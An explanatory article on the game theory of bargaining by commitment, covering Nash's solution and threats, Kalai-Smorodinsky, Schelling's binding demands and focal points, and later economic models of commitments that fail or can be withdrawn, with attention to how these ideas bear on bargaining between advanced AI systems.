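# Bargaining by commitment among fully informed agents

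## The bargaining problem and the argument from commitment

In a bargaining problem, several agreements are better for everyone than no agreement, but the parties rank those agreements differently. For example, an employer and a union disagree about the wage even though both lose from a strike. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has dealt with such problems since around 1950. Part of that work concerns commitment, in which a party can bind itself in advance to a policy ("I will take nothing less than 60 percent") and the other party can see that it has.

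According to one argument, if both parties can bind themselves in this way and each can see what the other has done, they will reach a predictable split without a fight. Writers on advanced AI often apply this argument to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because software might be able to make promises it cannot break and let others inspect how it works. A very small bargaining problem is enough to introduce the concepts needed to check the argument.

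### Ten dollars

Ann and Ben can have $10 if they agree on how to divide it. If they don't agree, they get nothing.

A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, and here payoffs can equal dollars. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the parties get if they fail to agree. In this example, it is (0, 0), with Ann's payoff first. If a friend had promised Ann $3, to be paid only if the talks broke down, the disagreement point would be (3, 0), and Ann would have no reason to accept $2 from Ben.

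An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could improve it for one party without making another worse off. Taking $4 each and leaving $2 unclaimed is inefficient. Every split of the full $10 is efficient, including $5 each, $9 to $1, and $10 to nothing, so efficiency doesn't determine how the parties divide the money.

Ann and Ben now each write a demand on a slip of paper without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to $10 or less, both get what they asked for; otherwise neither gets anything. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. Demands of $7 and $3 form one because Ann gets nothing if she asks for more and gets less if she asks for less, and the same is true for Ben. But every other pair of demands that adds up to $10 is an equilibrium too. So is the pair in which both demand the full $10, since both get nothing and neither can do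 better by changing only their own demand.

To push Ben towards one of these outcomes, Ann needs a credible commitment, meaning one that binds her future conduct and that Ben has good reason to believe. Suppose she signs a contract under which she forfeits $20 if she ever accepts less than $7, and shows it to Ben. She would now rather walk away than take $5. Ben knows this, so his best reply is to take $3. But if Ben has already signed the same contract, they both get nothing. Commitments can also be conditional on what the other party has committed to. For example, Ann could commit to settle for $5 with anyone who has committed to accept $5, and to hold out for $7 otherwise.

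What each party knows about the other also matters. A fact is common knowledge when both parties know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If Ben has read Ann's contract but Ann isn't sure that he has, the contract is not common knowledge, and she can't be sure it will work.

Two other games come up often in this literature. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money and decides only after hearing the offer will take $1, but one who can credibly commit beforehand to refuse anything under $9 might get $9.

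In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. A driver does best by driving on while the other swerves, loses a little by swerving alone, and does far worse in a crash. The game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises. In each, one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

### Which split?

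Equilibrium leaves every division of the $10 open, so selecting one requires a further criterion. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed to state conditions that any reasonable answer should meet and find which answers meet them. His bargainers are highly rational, equal in bargaining skill, and fully informed about each other's preferences. They can also agree to lotteries, so a coin toss between two agreements counts as an agreement.

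A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement from the possible ones. Nash required that the rule never pick an agreement if another is better for both parties, and that it give equal payoffs when the situation is symmetric. The choice must not depend on the zero or unit of either party's payoff scale, because both are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. Under the last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, a rule that picks an agreement from a set of options must still pick it when other options are removed.

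Only one rule meets all of these. Write u₁ and u₂ for the two payoffs and d₁ and d₂ for the disagreement payoffs. The Nash solution is the feasible agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

the product of the two gains over disagreement. With Ann and Ben's $10, an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, while $6 to $4 gives 24 and $8 to $2 gives 16, so the rule picks $5 each.

The proof starts by setting the disagreement point to zero and rescaling both parties' payoffs so that the product-maximising agreement is at (1, 1). No feasible agreement can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because a lottery between it and (1, 1), with the right odds, would have a payoff product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one edge along the line where payoffs sum to 2. If the parties could choose any point in that square, symmetry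 and efficiency would leave only (1, 1). The feasible set is part of the square and contains (1, 1), so (1, 1) is also its solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The product rule can give the two bargainers numerically unequal gains. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money, and the solution has Bill give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but each man's units are arbitrary, so the gap doesn't show who did better.

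The fourth condition has drawn most of the fire. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) sums up the long-standing complaint: shrinking the set of options can shift bargaining power a great deal, and Nash's condition holds the choice fixed anyway. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions also singles out exactly one rule, and a different one. They dropped independence and required that a party never lose when its options improve across the board. Let b₁ and b₂ be the most each party could get from any feasible agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement at which

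(u₁ − d₁) / (b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (b₂ − d₂),

so that each side's gain is the same fraction of its best feasible gain.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules agree on the $10 but differ when the options are lopsided. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (0, 6), (6, 6) and (10, 0), with Ann's payoff listed first. Ann can get at most 10 and Ben at most 6. Beyond (6, 6), Ben loses 1.5 units for each extra unit Ann gets. Nash's rule picks (6, 6), where the product of their payoffs is highest at 36 (at (7, 4.5), for example, it is 31.5). Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each party the same share of its maximum, about 71 percent, which comes to roughly (7.14, 4.29). If all the agreements that give Ann more than 6 were removed, both rules would pick (6, 6), so Ann's payoff would fall by about 1.14 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and stay the same under Nash.

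That case may seem to favor the Nash solution, at least to Ben, but another favors the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (0, 10), (7.5, 7.5) and (10, 0), both rules pick (7.5, 7.5). If the third corner moves out to (10, 7), Ben can get at least as much as before for any given payoff to Ann, and often more. Yet the Nash solution moves to (10, 7), which reduces Ben's payoff from 7.5 to 7, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives both parties about 7.69.

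Both rules are defensible, and more recent work has not settled which is better. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asked which bargaining outcomes a society can most easily sustain as a norm when its members can deviate at a cost. The answer is the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on the technological assumptions.

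This matters a good deal when agents can commit. In the lopsided example, Ann does better under Kalai-Smorodinsky and Ben does better under Nash. If Ann binds herself to insist on her Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff of 7.14 and Ben binds himself to insist on his Nash payoff of 6, no feasible agreement satisfies both, and they get (0, 0) even though each followed a respectable theory of rational bargaining.

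### The argument, step by step

Nash simply assumed that two rational people would agree. The argument from commitment tries to derive the agreement from what the parties can do and know:

1. Each party can bind itself to any bargaining policy, including a conditional one.
2. Each knows the policy to which the other has bound itself, and this is common knowledge.
3. Each can think without limit, so it can work out the consequences of any pair of policies.
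4. Fighting wastes resources that the parties could have divided between them.
5. So both foresee the result of mutual commitment, and they accept that result at once.

The fifth step needs an assumption beyond the other four, that mutual commitment has a single result for both parties to foresee. Each party's policy can depend on the other's. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, gives a simplified example in which an AI demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half and fights over any disagreement. The result of two such policies is easy enough to compute once both are in place, but it is harder to say why the parties would have chosen them.

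People who make the argument often conflate two conclusions, that there will be no fight and that one particular split will result.

Suppose Ann and Ben can fight over the $10, each wins with probability one half, and the fight costs each of them $2. Each then expects $3 from fighting ($5 on average, less the cost), so both are better off with any division that gives each of them more than $3. *The puzzle of war*, an essay on why wars happen, calls the set of such divisions the bargaining range. The range exists because fighting is wasteful, and it supports the claim that there will be no fight, since two clever parties seem to have no reason to waste $4 when many divisions would leave them both better off.

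But the range runs from just over $3 to just under $7, and the fact that fighting is wasteful doesn't determine which point the parties should choose. They need a rule, such as Nash's, and a reason for both of them to use the same one. They also can't postpone the choice. If Ann and Ben each commit to accepting no less than $6, they fight even though both demands lie inside the range. So the claim that the parties will avoid fighting doesn't depend on any particular split, but it does require some way for them to avoid incompatible demands.

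The predicted split also depends on the disagreement point. If Ann would win the fight four times out of five, she expects $6 from it and Ben expects nothing, and both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give her $8. Each party therefore has a reason to try to change what would happen if talks failed. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes how two players' choices of fallback strategy together determine the disagreement point, and Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, had already extended his theory to threats.

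The premises match the known reasons why rational parties fight fairly well. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, sorts these into private information that a party has reason to hide, inability to commit to a peaceful settlement, and miscoordination, where the parties fail to settle on the same peaceful outcome even though some are available. The power to bind oneself removes the inability to commit, and knowledge of the other's policy removes much of the private information. The fifth step has to deal with miscoordination.

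These questions apply to real systems as well as hypothetical minds. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a benchmark on which self-interested language-model agents bargain over several resources and write their own contracts, in forms ranging from formal to natural language. Designers of such systems can already choose how much commitment and mutual knowledge to allow.

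Researchers examined the argument's premises at different times and mostly in different fields. In the 1950s Nash and the economist Thomas Schelling studied the power to bind oneself through threats and demands that a party cannot take back. Economists returned to this power between 1982 and 2008, studying commitments that can fail, that a party can withdraw, or that a party only pretends to have made. From 2004 computer scientists and game theorists formalized the premise of mutual knowledge, using programs that read each other's code before acting.

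Two schools of decision theory bear on the fifth step. Superrationality means choosing on the assumption that others who reason alike will choose alike. Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Under either theory, shared reasoning might lead two parties to the same answer without any binding device. Proposals since 2013 for refusing unfair offers and discounting threats mainly concern the claim that one particular split will result. Since 2017 there has also been a dispute over whether informed superintelligences would ever fight, which concerns the claim that there will be peace and the premise that fighting is wasteful for everyone involved.

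Researchers began to question the assumption of unlimited thinking in 2019, with work on commitment races, in which each agent gains by committing before it learns or thinks about the other's commitments. Since 2021 several researchers have returned to the fifth step and asked whether very capable agents could still commit to incompatible demands. Related work accepts that they could and looks for ways to limit the harm. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) starts from games like Chicken, in which the players may fail to reach any efficient outcome, and studies programs that can renegotiate.

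## Nash's threats and Schelling's binding demands, 1950–1960

In his 1950 paper Nash considered only situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The worst either can do is refuse to deal, so neither can change the disagreement point. Only the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains then satisfies his four conditions. When the parties can pay each other in money, and each additional dollar is worth as much to them as the one before, that agreement gives both the same profit.

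Bargainers can often threaten something worse than refusing a deal, such as a strike or an invasion. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to such threats by letting each party commit in advance to what it will do if the talks fail. This was the first precise account of how commitments determine the split. Three years later, Schelling considered parties who can also bind themselves to their demands, and he found no single split in that case.

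### Threats, then demands

Nash derived his solution in two ways, from a set of axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself. The model has four stages:

1. Each party binds itself to a threat, a course of action it must carry out if they fail to agree.
2. Each learns the other's threat.
3. Each names a demand without seeing the other's.
4. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for. If not, both carry out their threats.

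A threat in this sense can be harmless, since a party may choose simply to walk away. Nash called the process a two-move game because only the first and third stages involve a decision. Duman and Trockel (2020) quote the passage in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*.

A party can choose its best threat only if it knows what split each pair of threats will lead to, so the analysis has to start with the demands. When the parties make their demands, their threats are already fixed, and they are in the same position as Ann and Ben with their slips of paper, where every efficient split was an equilibrium. Nash called this a "troublesome non-uniqueness" and proposed to resolve it by "smoothing" the game, that is, blurring the line between compatible and incompatible demands.

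Suppose Ann and Ben aren't quite sure that there is exactly $10 to divide. Demands that add up to slightly more might still go through, with a chance that falls quickly as the total rises. Say Ann asks for $7 and Ben for $3. If Ann asks for another 7 cents, she gets 1 percent more whenever the demands go through. If Ben asks for another 7 cents, he gets 2.3 percent more. Either increase adds the same risk that the demands won't go through. So if the extra risk is just enough to stop Ann from asking for more, it isn't enough to stop Ben. They have equal reason to stop only when 7 cents is the same proportion of both demands, which happens at $5 each.

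The general proof is short. Measure payoffs from the disagreement point, and let h(x₁, x₂) be the probability that demands x₁ and x₂ turn out to be compatible. It equals 1 for all feasible demands and drops rapidly but continuously towards 0 beyond them. Ann chooses x₁ to maximise x₁ × h, and Ben chooses x₂ to maximise x₂ × h. Now take the pair of demands that maximises

x₁ × x₂ × h(x₁, x₂).

With x₂ held fixed, Ann's demand in that pair also maximises x₁ × h, so she can't do better by changing it. The same is true for Ben, so the pair is an equilibrium of the smoothed game. As the smoothing shrinks to zero, the pair approaches the feasible pair with the largest x₁ × x₂, the Nash solution.

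Duman and Trockel prove that the smoothed game has no other equilibrium for one bell-shaped form of blur. With their smoothing parameter at 0.01, Ann and Ben would each ask for about $5.05 and clash about 1 percent of the time. Other forms of blur can allow more equilibria, but the Nash solution is the only split that survives under all the forms Nash allowed.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their 1957 survey of game theory, granted that Nash's argument was ingenious and mathematically sound but did not see why it was relevant. Duman and Trockel have a sharper objection. Nash's blur produces the even split because it treats the two parties alike, and they show that a lopsided blur supports a lopsided split equally well. For example, multiplying Ann's demand by h raised to the power 0.71 and Ben's by h raised to the power 1.67 makes overshooting damage Ben's prospects more than hers,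 and gives Ann $7 and Ben $3. Every efficient split that gives both parties something passes the test for exactly one such weighting.

A defender of Nash could reply that two parties with the same information should assign the same probability to a clash between their demands, which would justify treating the uncertainty about what is feasible as symmetric. That is a fair reply for agents who are nearly certain what is feasible. But agents who know exactly what is feasible have no such uncertainty, and every efficient split is still an equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, try to better justify the choice of equilibrium by formalising a different suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue.

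### What a threat is worth

If the demand stage does end at the Nash solution, the parties can work out which threats to choose. The calculation is simplest when payoffs are in money that the parties can pass between them, and Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, set it out for that case. Let s be the largest total the parties can reach together, and let π₁ and π₂ be what they would have left if they carried out their threats. Agreement gains them s − π₁ − π₂ between them, and they share that gain equally. Party 1 therefore gets

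π₁ + ½(s − π₁ − π₂) = ½s + ½(π₁ − π₂),

and party 2 gets ½s − ½(π₁ − π₂). The threats don't change s, so they matter only through the difference π₁ − π₂, which party 1 wants to make as large as possible and party 2 as small as possible.

This contest over the difference is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann had proved that every finite two-person game of this kind has a value. Call it δ. Party 1 has a strategy, possibly a randomised one, that guarantees an average difference of at least δ, and party 2 has one that holds it to δ. So the split is

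½s + ½δ for party 1, and ½s − ½δ for party 2.

Each side gets half the joint maximum, plus or minus half the value of the game over the difference.

Ann and Ben are again dividing $10. If each can only walk away, the difference δ between their disagreement payoffs is 0 and they get $5 each. Now suppose Ann can also commit to an attack that would leave her at −1 and Ben at −5. Committing to it raises δ from 0 to −1 − (−5) = 4, which favors her, so she commits and the split is 5 + 2 = $7 for Ann and 5 − 2 = $3 for Ben. Dividing the gain from agreement equally gives the same split. Starting from −1 and −5, an agreement to share $10 improves their joint position by $16, and adding $8 to each disagreement payoff gives 7 and 3.

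The attack never happens, but the threat of it gets Ann $2 more, because Ben has more to lose from a breakdown than she does. In general, a threat that would cost the threatener c and the victim h if carried out moves ½(h − c) from the victim to the threatener. If the attack also cost Ann $5, she would gain nothing by threatening it.

If Ben has an identical attack and the damage adds up, both of them commit to attacking, since whoever held back would end up with $3. If they then failed to agree, each would be left at −$6, and the split returns to $5 each. Neither gains from being able to attack, but failing to agree would cost them $22 between them, compared with $10 when neither could attack.

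Ann's $7 also depends on her being bound to carry out her threat. Once the talks have failed, she would rather have nothing than lose a dollar, so Ben would ignore the threat if he thought she was free to choose. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, player 1 can either take part in a project worth 6 in total or shut it down, leaving both players with nothing. If she takes part, player 2 decides whether she gets 1 and he gets 5, or she gets 2 and he gets 4. Without commitment, she takes part and he chooses 1 for her and 5 for himself. With binding threats, the solution is 3 each, so player 2 has to compensate her for not shutting the project down. If player 2 could make her lose 1 when she shuts it down, the solution would be 2.5 for her and 3.5 for him.

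Nash assumed that the parties would have to carry out their threats but didn't explain what would force them to. Abreu and Pearce regard this as a real weakness of his one-off game. When they apply similar reasoning to two parties who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, they find enforcement much less of a problem.

Threat power can be hard to spot. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in a working paper also titled *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe a game with four possible outcomes: (2, 1), (−1, −2), (−2, −1) and (1, 2). Player 1 chooses between the first pair of outcomes and the second pair, and player 2 decides which outcome in the pair occurs. The list of outcomes is symmetric between the players, and each can guarantee an average of 0 and no more. Player 1 still gets 2 of the maximum total of 3, and player 2 gets 1, because player 1 can finish 1 ahead whatever player 2 does by choosing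 the first pair, so δ is 1.

Several theorists arrived at this solution or extended it. In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to value positions in games with any number of players, but it did not account for how much a threat would hurt the party making it. In the project example, his values stay at 3.5 and 2.5 whether or not player 1 may have to pay for the shutdown. John Harsanyi (1963) used Nash's treatment of threats to correct this. Kohlberg and Neyman later derived Harsanyi's solution from axioms, gave it a simpler formula, and extended it to games in which the players have private information. Their main new axiom, balanced threats, is roughly that if no group of players can threaten the rest, threats should give nobody an advantage. With two players and no private information, their value equals Nash's.

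Kalai and Kalai (2013) found the two-player formula independently and called the result the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. They divide any game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they agree on what to do. In the competitive part, each player receives half of their own payoff minus the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's coco value is the best result of the cooperative part plus that player's value in the competitive part. For Ann's attack, the coco values are 5 + 2 and 5 − 2, the same $7 and $3.

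With more players, the power to block production can be worth a lot. Kohlberg and Neyman consider a regulator whose approval a large number of people need before they can produce anything, and they value the regulator's position at 25 percent of total output. If the producers need approval from two regulators, the two positions are worth 42 percent together, but if either regulator's approval is enough, they are worth only 8.5 percent together. A single regulator's position would be worth about 6 percent if the regulator could expect a penalty of half the value of any output blocked without good reason.

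Nash's solution is a plausible prediction of what ruthless and fully committed parties would do. It is much less attractive as a standard for what they should accept, because it rewards people for acquiring ways to hurt each other. Since 2013, several writers have proposed solutions that discount threats.

### Binding the demand itself

Harsanyi had already reached the Nash solution by another route in 1956, as *The Harsanyi–Schelling Debate on the Axiom of Symmetry* recounts. He started from a model that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had published in 1930. In it, each party divides what it would lose by accepting the other's current offer by what it would lose in a breakdown, and the party with the smaller ratio concedes. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $10, and Ann asks for $7 while Ben asks for $6. Ann would lose $3 of her $7 by accepting Ben's offer, and Ben would lose $3 of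 his $6 by accepting hers. Ann's ratio is smaller, so she concedes next, and such concessions end at $5 each.

The model works only if Ann is able to concede. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied how a party can gain by making itself unable to concede. He noted that at any outcome within the bargaining range, at least one party would accept less rather than lose the deal, and both parties know it. So he looked to the parties' tactics to explain the outcome, above all to tactics that eliminate their own options: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

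Schelling's main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer would like to convince the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. That makes his claim true, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

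Schelling pointed out that the seller could get around the bet by finding the third party and offering a small sum to cancel it, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. The bet moves the negotiation to someone else, who the buyer hopes will be harder to reach or less willing to give way. A buyer could make the commitment firmer by betting with so many people that bringing them all into the talks would be too expensive.

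Most of his other examples depend on institutions. Union leaders stir up their members so much before wage talks that a leader who settled for less than the union demanded would lose his job. American negotiators can hold a position firmly when Congress has written it into law and won't meet again in time to change it. In these cases a negotiator with less authority gets better terms. But each side may have such a device, and neither may know how firmly the other is committed, so both can end up in positions they can't retreat from.

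Schelling also described a world without these practical difficulties, which comes very close to the premises of the argument from commitment. Everyone there regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, and the parties know each other's true limits. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other party can only accept or refuse it, and accepts. There is no fight, but the split can be about as uneven as those limits allow.

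Schelling then supposed that the parties bargain by letter, and that a commitment takes effect when its author signs it, before the other side can read it. Two letters with incompatible binding demands can now cross in the post, and the sale is lost. Fear of this outcome may keep both parties from committing. A party known to be unable to receive messages may also have an advantage, because the other can't deter it by committing first. Only the other party's restraint can then prevent a stalemate.

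When Ann and Ben bargain over $10 in Nash's model, Ann binds herself to what she will do if the talks fail. But she can't bind herself in advance to what she will accept, and she can't show Ben her demand before he names his. Her threat to attack is worth $2 to her. In the cross-my-heart world, by contrast, if she speaks first, she can commit to attack unless Ben lets her have the whole $10 and adds $4.99 of his own. Refusing would leave him at −5, so he pays, and she has $14.99. If Ben speaks first and binds himself to keep $9.99, threatening to attack is no use to Ann because he can't change his mind, so she takes the remaining cent. If both bind themselves before hearing from the other, they may lose the $10 and suffer the attack too.

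These outcomes depend on the order in which the parties commit, which Nash's model leaves out. His parties make their final demands at the same time, after both threats are known, and he needs the smoothing argument to choose between the possible results. There is therefore a single answer when the parties can commit to threats but cannot commit to demands in advance. If they can also commit to demands in advance, the answer depends on who commits first and who finds out in time. In *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, his direct reply to Nash and others, Schelling went further and argued that a pure bargaining game without moves may not exist.

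The two theories also differ on which threats are useful. Under Nash's formula, Ann gains nothing by threatening an attack that would cost her $5 and Ben $1. Schelling held that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the victim, as long as the victim believes it. An example is a threat to smash someone's old car with one's own new one. If Ann commits first to attacking unless Ben pays, he will pay up to $1 to avoid the attack.

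Some of Schelling's commitments are conditional. In one of his games, North is about to make a move that would benefit him at East's expense, and East can respond with a move that hurts them both. If East commits in advance to one of his own moves, North still gets his way. East has to commit to a rule that he will make the harmful move if North moves and refrain if North doesn't. In another game, East needs both a threat and a promise, since North has no reason to cooperate if East remains free to exploit him afterwards. The rules in Schelling's 1956 games respond to the other player's moves but don't go further and respond to his commitments.

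Schelling wrote that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, and that most of the available methods are ambiguous or unreliable. He also saw that when a threat has failed, both parties would like to undo the commitment behind it, though they may disagree about how, because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes. In the 1980s, economists began to build formal models of commitments that can fail or be withdrawn.

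### Focal points

If logic and threats don't settle the split, the parties need some other reason to expect the same one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling proposed that they look for a focal point, an outcome that stands out to both and that each expects the other to expect. He tested the idea by giving questionnaires to small groups of people. In one question, two partners had to divide $100 without communicating, under the same rules as Ann and Ben's slips of paper. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50.

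That result fits Nash's solution, but others fit less well. In another question, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to cover a $25 tax between them. Each wrote down the share he would pay, and if the shares fell short, each would owe the full $25. Schelling noted that this is equivalent to the $100 problem, since each person in effect pays $25 and they divide a $25 refund. Yet 12 of the 16 people he asked chose to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, which changed what stood out but not the amounts at stake, most people went back to an even split.

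The samples were small and informal, and the subjects were ordinary people answering hypothetical questions, so the results are weak evidence about ideal reasoners. They do show that people can coordinate on a split for reasons that Nash's theory leaves out, since his rule depends only on the payoffs. Even a party who dislikes the focal point may accept it. In a game that paid the first player $3 and the second $2 if both chose heads, and the reverse if both chose tails, 15 of 22 people in the second player's position chose heads.

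Focal points matter even when people can talk. In a later interview with the Richmond Fed, Schelling said open negotiations also need something to bring the parties to a common expectation of the outcome. Ann and Ben can make any number of proposals, but each still needs a reason to think the other won't concede more.

Harsanyi wanted to keep such features out of the theory. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Harsanyi thought rational behaviour in a game should depend only on the payoffs, and that he later worked with Reinhard Selten on a rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game, published in 1988. Responding to an early version of this project in 1960, Schelling argued that any such theory becomes self-enforcing once everyone accepts it. If Ann and Ben each expect the other to follow Nash's rule, each does best to follow it, but the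 same would be true of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. On this view, a theorist who predicts one split for all rational bargainers may be right, provided the bargainers have all adopted the same theory.

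## Commitments that fail, are withdrawn or are bluffed, 1982–2024

Schelling had warned that most ways of binding oneself are unreliable. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford included this unreliability in a two-stage model. Both parties first announce a demand at the same time, without knowing how large the penalty for backing down will be. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns its own penalty. Both then decide, again at the same time, whether to stick to their demand or accept the other's offer. If both stick, there is no deal.

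Crawford found that when commitments are weak, in the sense that a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement, as Dutta (2011) explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. A simplified version of the game, in which backing down turns out to be either costless or impossible, shows why.

### Weak commitments and strong ones

Suppose Ann and Ben can each try to bind themselves to demanding $7 of the $10. Each attempt holds with probability s, independently of the other. If both attempts hold, both get nothing. If only one holds, that party gets $7 and the other gets $3. If neither holds, or nobody tries, they get $5 each.

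When Ben doesn't try, Ann expects 5 + 2s from trying and 5 from holding back, so she tries. When Ben does try, she expects 5 − 2s from holding back, since she ends up with $3 whenever his attempt holds. If she tries too, she expects

7s(1 − s) + 3s(1 − s) + 5(1 − s)² = 5 − 5s².

That is better than 5 − 2s when s is below 0.4. In that range each of them does better by trying, whatever the other does. At s = 0.3 both try, 9 percent of bargains fail, and each expects $4.55. They would get $5 each if neither tried, but if Ann alone held back she would expect only $4.40. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both chosen otherwise. Weak commitments are tempting because both will rarely hold at once.

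When s, the chance that an attempt to commit succeeds, is above 0.4, the game becomes Chicken, and each bargainer wants to try only if the other doesn't. No bargain fails if they can agree on who gets to try. If they can't, and both randomise, each tries with probability 0.4/s. Each is then bound 40 percent of the time, so both are bound and the bargain fails 16 percent of the time, whatever the value of s.

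In this example, Ann and Ben can only ask for $7. In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) let negotiators choose any demand, and asked whether they could fail to agree when the size of the surplus and their rationality are common knowledge. Both sides move at the same time, and each either waits or pays a small cost c to bind itself to a share. If only one side is bound, the other takes what is left. If neither is bound, they divide the surplus in the ordinary way, which for Ann and Ben means $5 each. Their 2008 article also allowed for attempts to commit that fail.

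The result follows from ruling out choices a rational party would never make. Ann has no reason to pay for a commitment to $5 or less, because waiting gets her $5 if Ben isn't bound and everything he leaves if he is. The same is true for Ben, so each would commit only to more than $5, and any two commitments clash. Since asking for $10 is no more likely to cause a clash than asking for $6, anyone who tries to commit should ask for the full $10.

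That leaves each party a choice between waiting and trying for the whole $10. If Ben tries, Ann expects 5(1 − s) from waiting and 5(1 − s²) − c from trying. If c is small enough, trying is better for her at any s below 1, whether Ben tries or waits. The same is true for Ben, so both try, and the bargain fails with probability s². If s is 0.9, 81 percent of bargains fail and each party expects less than a dollar.

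If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them, one party commits and takes everything while the other waits. In the third, both randomise and usually clash. With a commitment cost of 10 cents, Ann and Ben would each commit 98 percent of the time, lose the $10 in 96 percent of cases, and expect 10 cents each. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only workable alternative to costly conflict is a very unequal relationship of authority, even though their model does not prevent the parties from compensating each other.

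The small cost matters to this argument. If commitments were free and held nine times in ten, both parties committing to $5 would also be an equilibrium. When commitments cost something, Ann would rather save the money and wait, so this is no longer an equilibrium. Ellingsen and Miettinen get similar results with free commitments only by also ruling out choices that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

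Their negotiators know all the payoffs and know that both of them are rational, but they don't know whether the other is making a commitment at the same moment. They can commit only to a number, not to a rule that responds to the other's commitment. The result shows that knowing all the payoffs is a poor substitute for seeing what the other side has committed to. It doesn't refute the argument from commitment, which assumes that the parties can see each other's commitments and can commit to such rules.

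*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) applies the same game to territorial disputes, where a country might commit itself by moving soldiers into contested land. In the 1750s Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley to support their claims. Neither government wanted a war, but local commanders clashed and neither side could back down. Baliga and Sjöström add that the parties can't simply negotiate a ban on such tactics, because the tactics are part of the negotiation.

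Other work changes how long commitments last and how many parties must agree. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments lapse at random and an uncommitted party can make a new one. The parties start with incompatible demands and settle when one commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* is about groups whose members can declare that they will vote against any proposal that gives them less than some threshold. An inefficient equilibrium always exists under unanimity, but every equilibrium is efficient under any majority rule. A majority can leave out a member who asks for too much, so a group may be able to protect itself from hard bargaining in a way that two parties can't.

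### Paying to back down

In the examples above, a commitment either holds completely or fails completely. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, considered commitments that a party can always withdraw, but with a loss that grows with the size of the retreat. Both sides know how large this loss would be. They simultaneously name the shares they want, and the Nash solution then determines the division, with any loss from retreating included in the payoffs. Under certain assumptions about these losses, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which a party gets a larger share the more it would lose from each further step back.

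Suppose Ann must pay a penalty of $2.50 for every dollar she retreats from her demand, while Ben must pay 50 cents. In equilibrium they ask for $7 and $3. If their demands overlapped by a cent, one of them would have to give it up. Including the penalty, that would cost Ann 3.5 cents, or 0.5 percent of her $7, and Ben 1.5 cents, or 0.5 percent of his $3. Under Nash's rule, the party with the smaller proportional loss retreats. Because the losses here are equal, neither can gain by asking for more. At $6 and $4, Ann could raise her demand and Ben would give way. With equal penalties, they would each ask for $5.

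This model supports both conclusions of the argument from commitment, since the parties don't fight and only one split results. But Muthoo takes the penalties for retreating as given. If Ann and Ben could choose their own, each would want a larger penalty than the other's, and they would compete through their choice of penalties instead.

The risk of a breakdown also depends on what the parties know about these costs. Dutta changed Crawford's model so that both parties learn both costs once their demands have clashed, which leaves less room for disagreement. Each party then sticks to its commitment if it finds that worthwhile, whereas Ellingsen and Miettinen assume a probability that the commitment holds.

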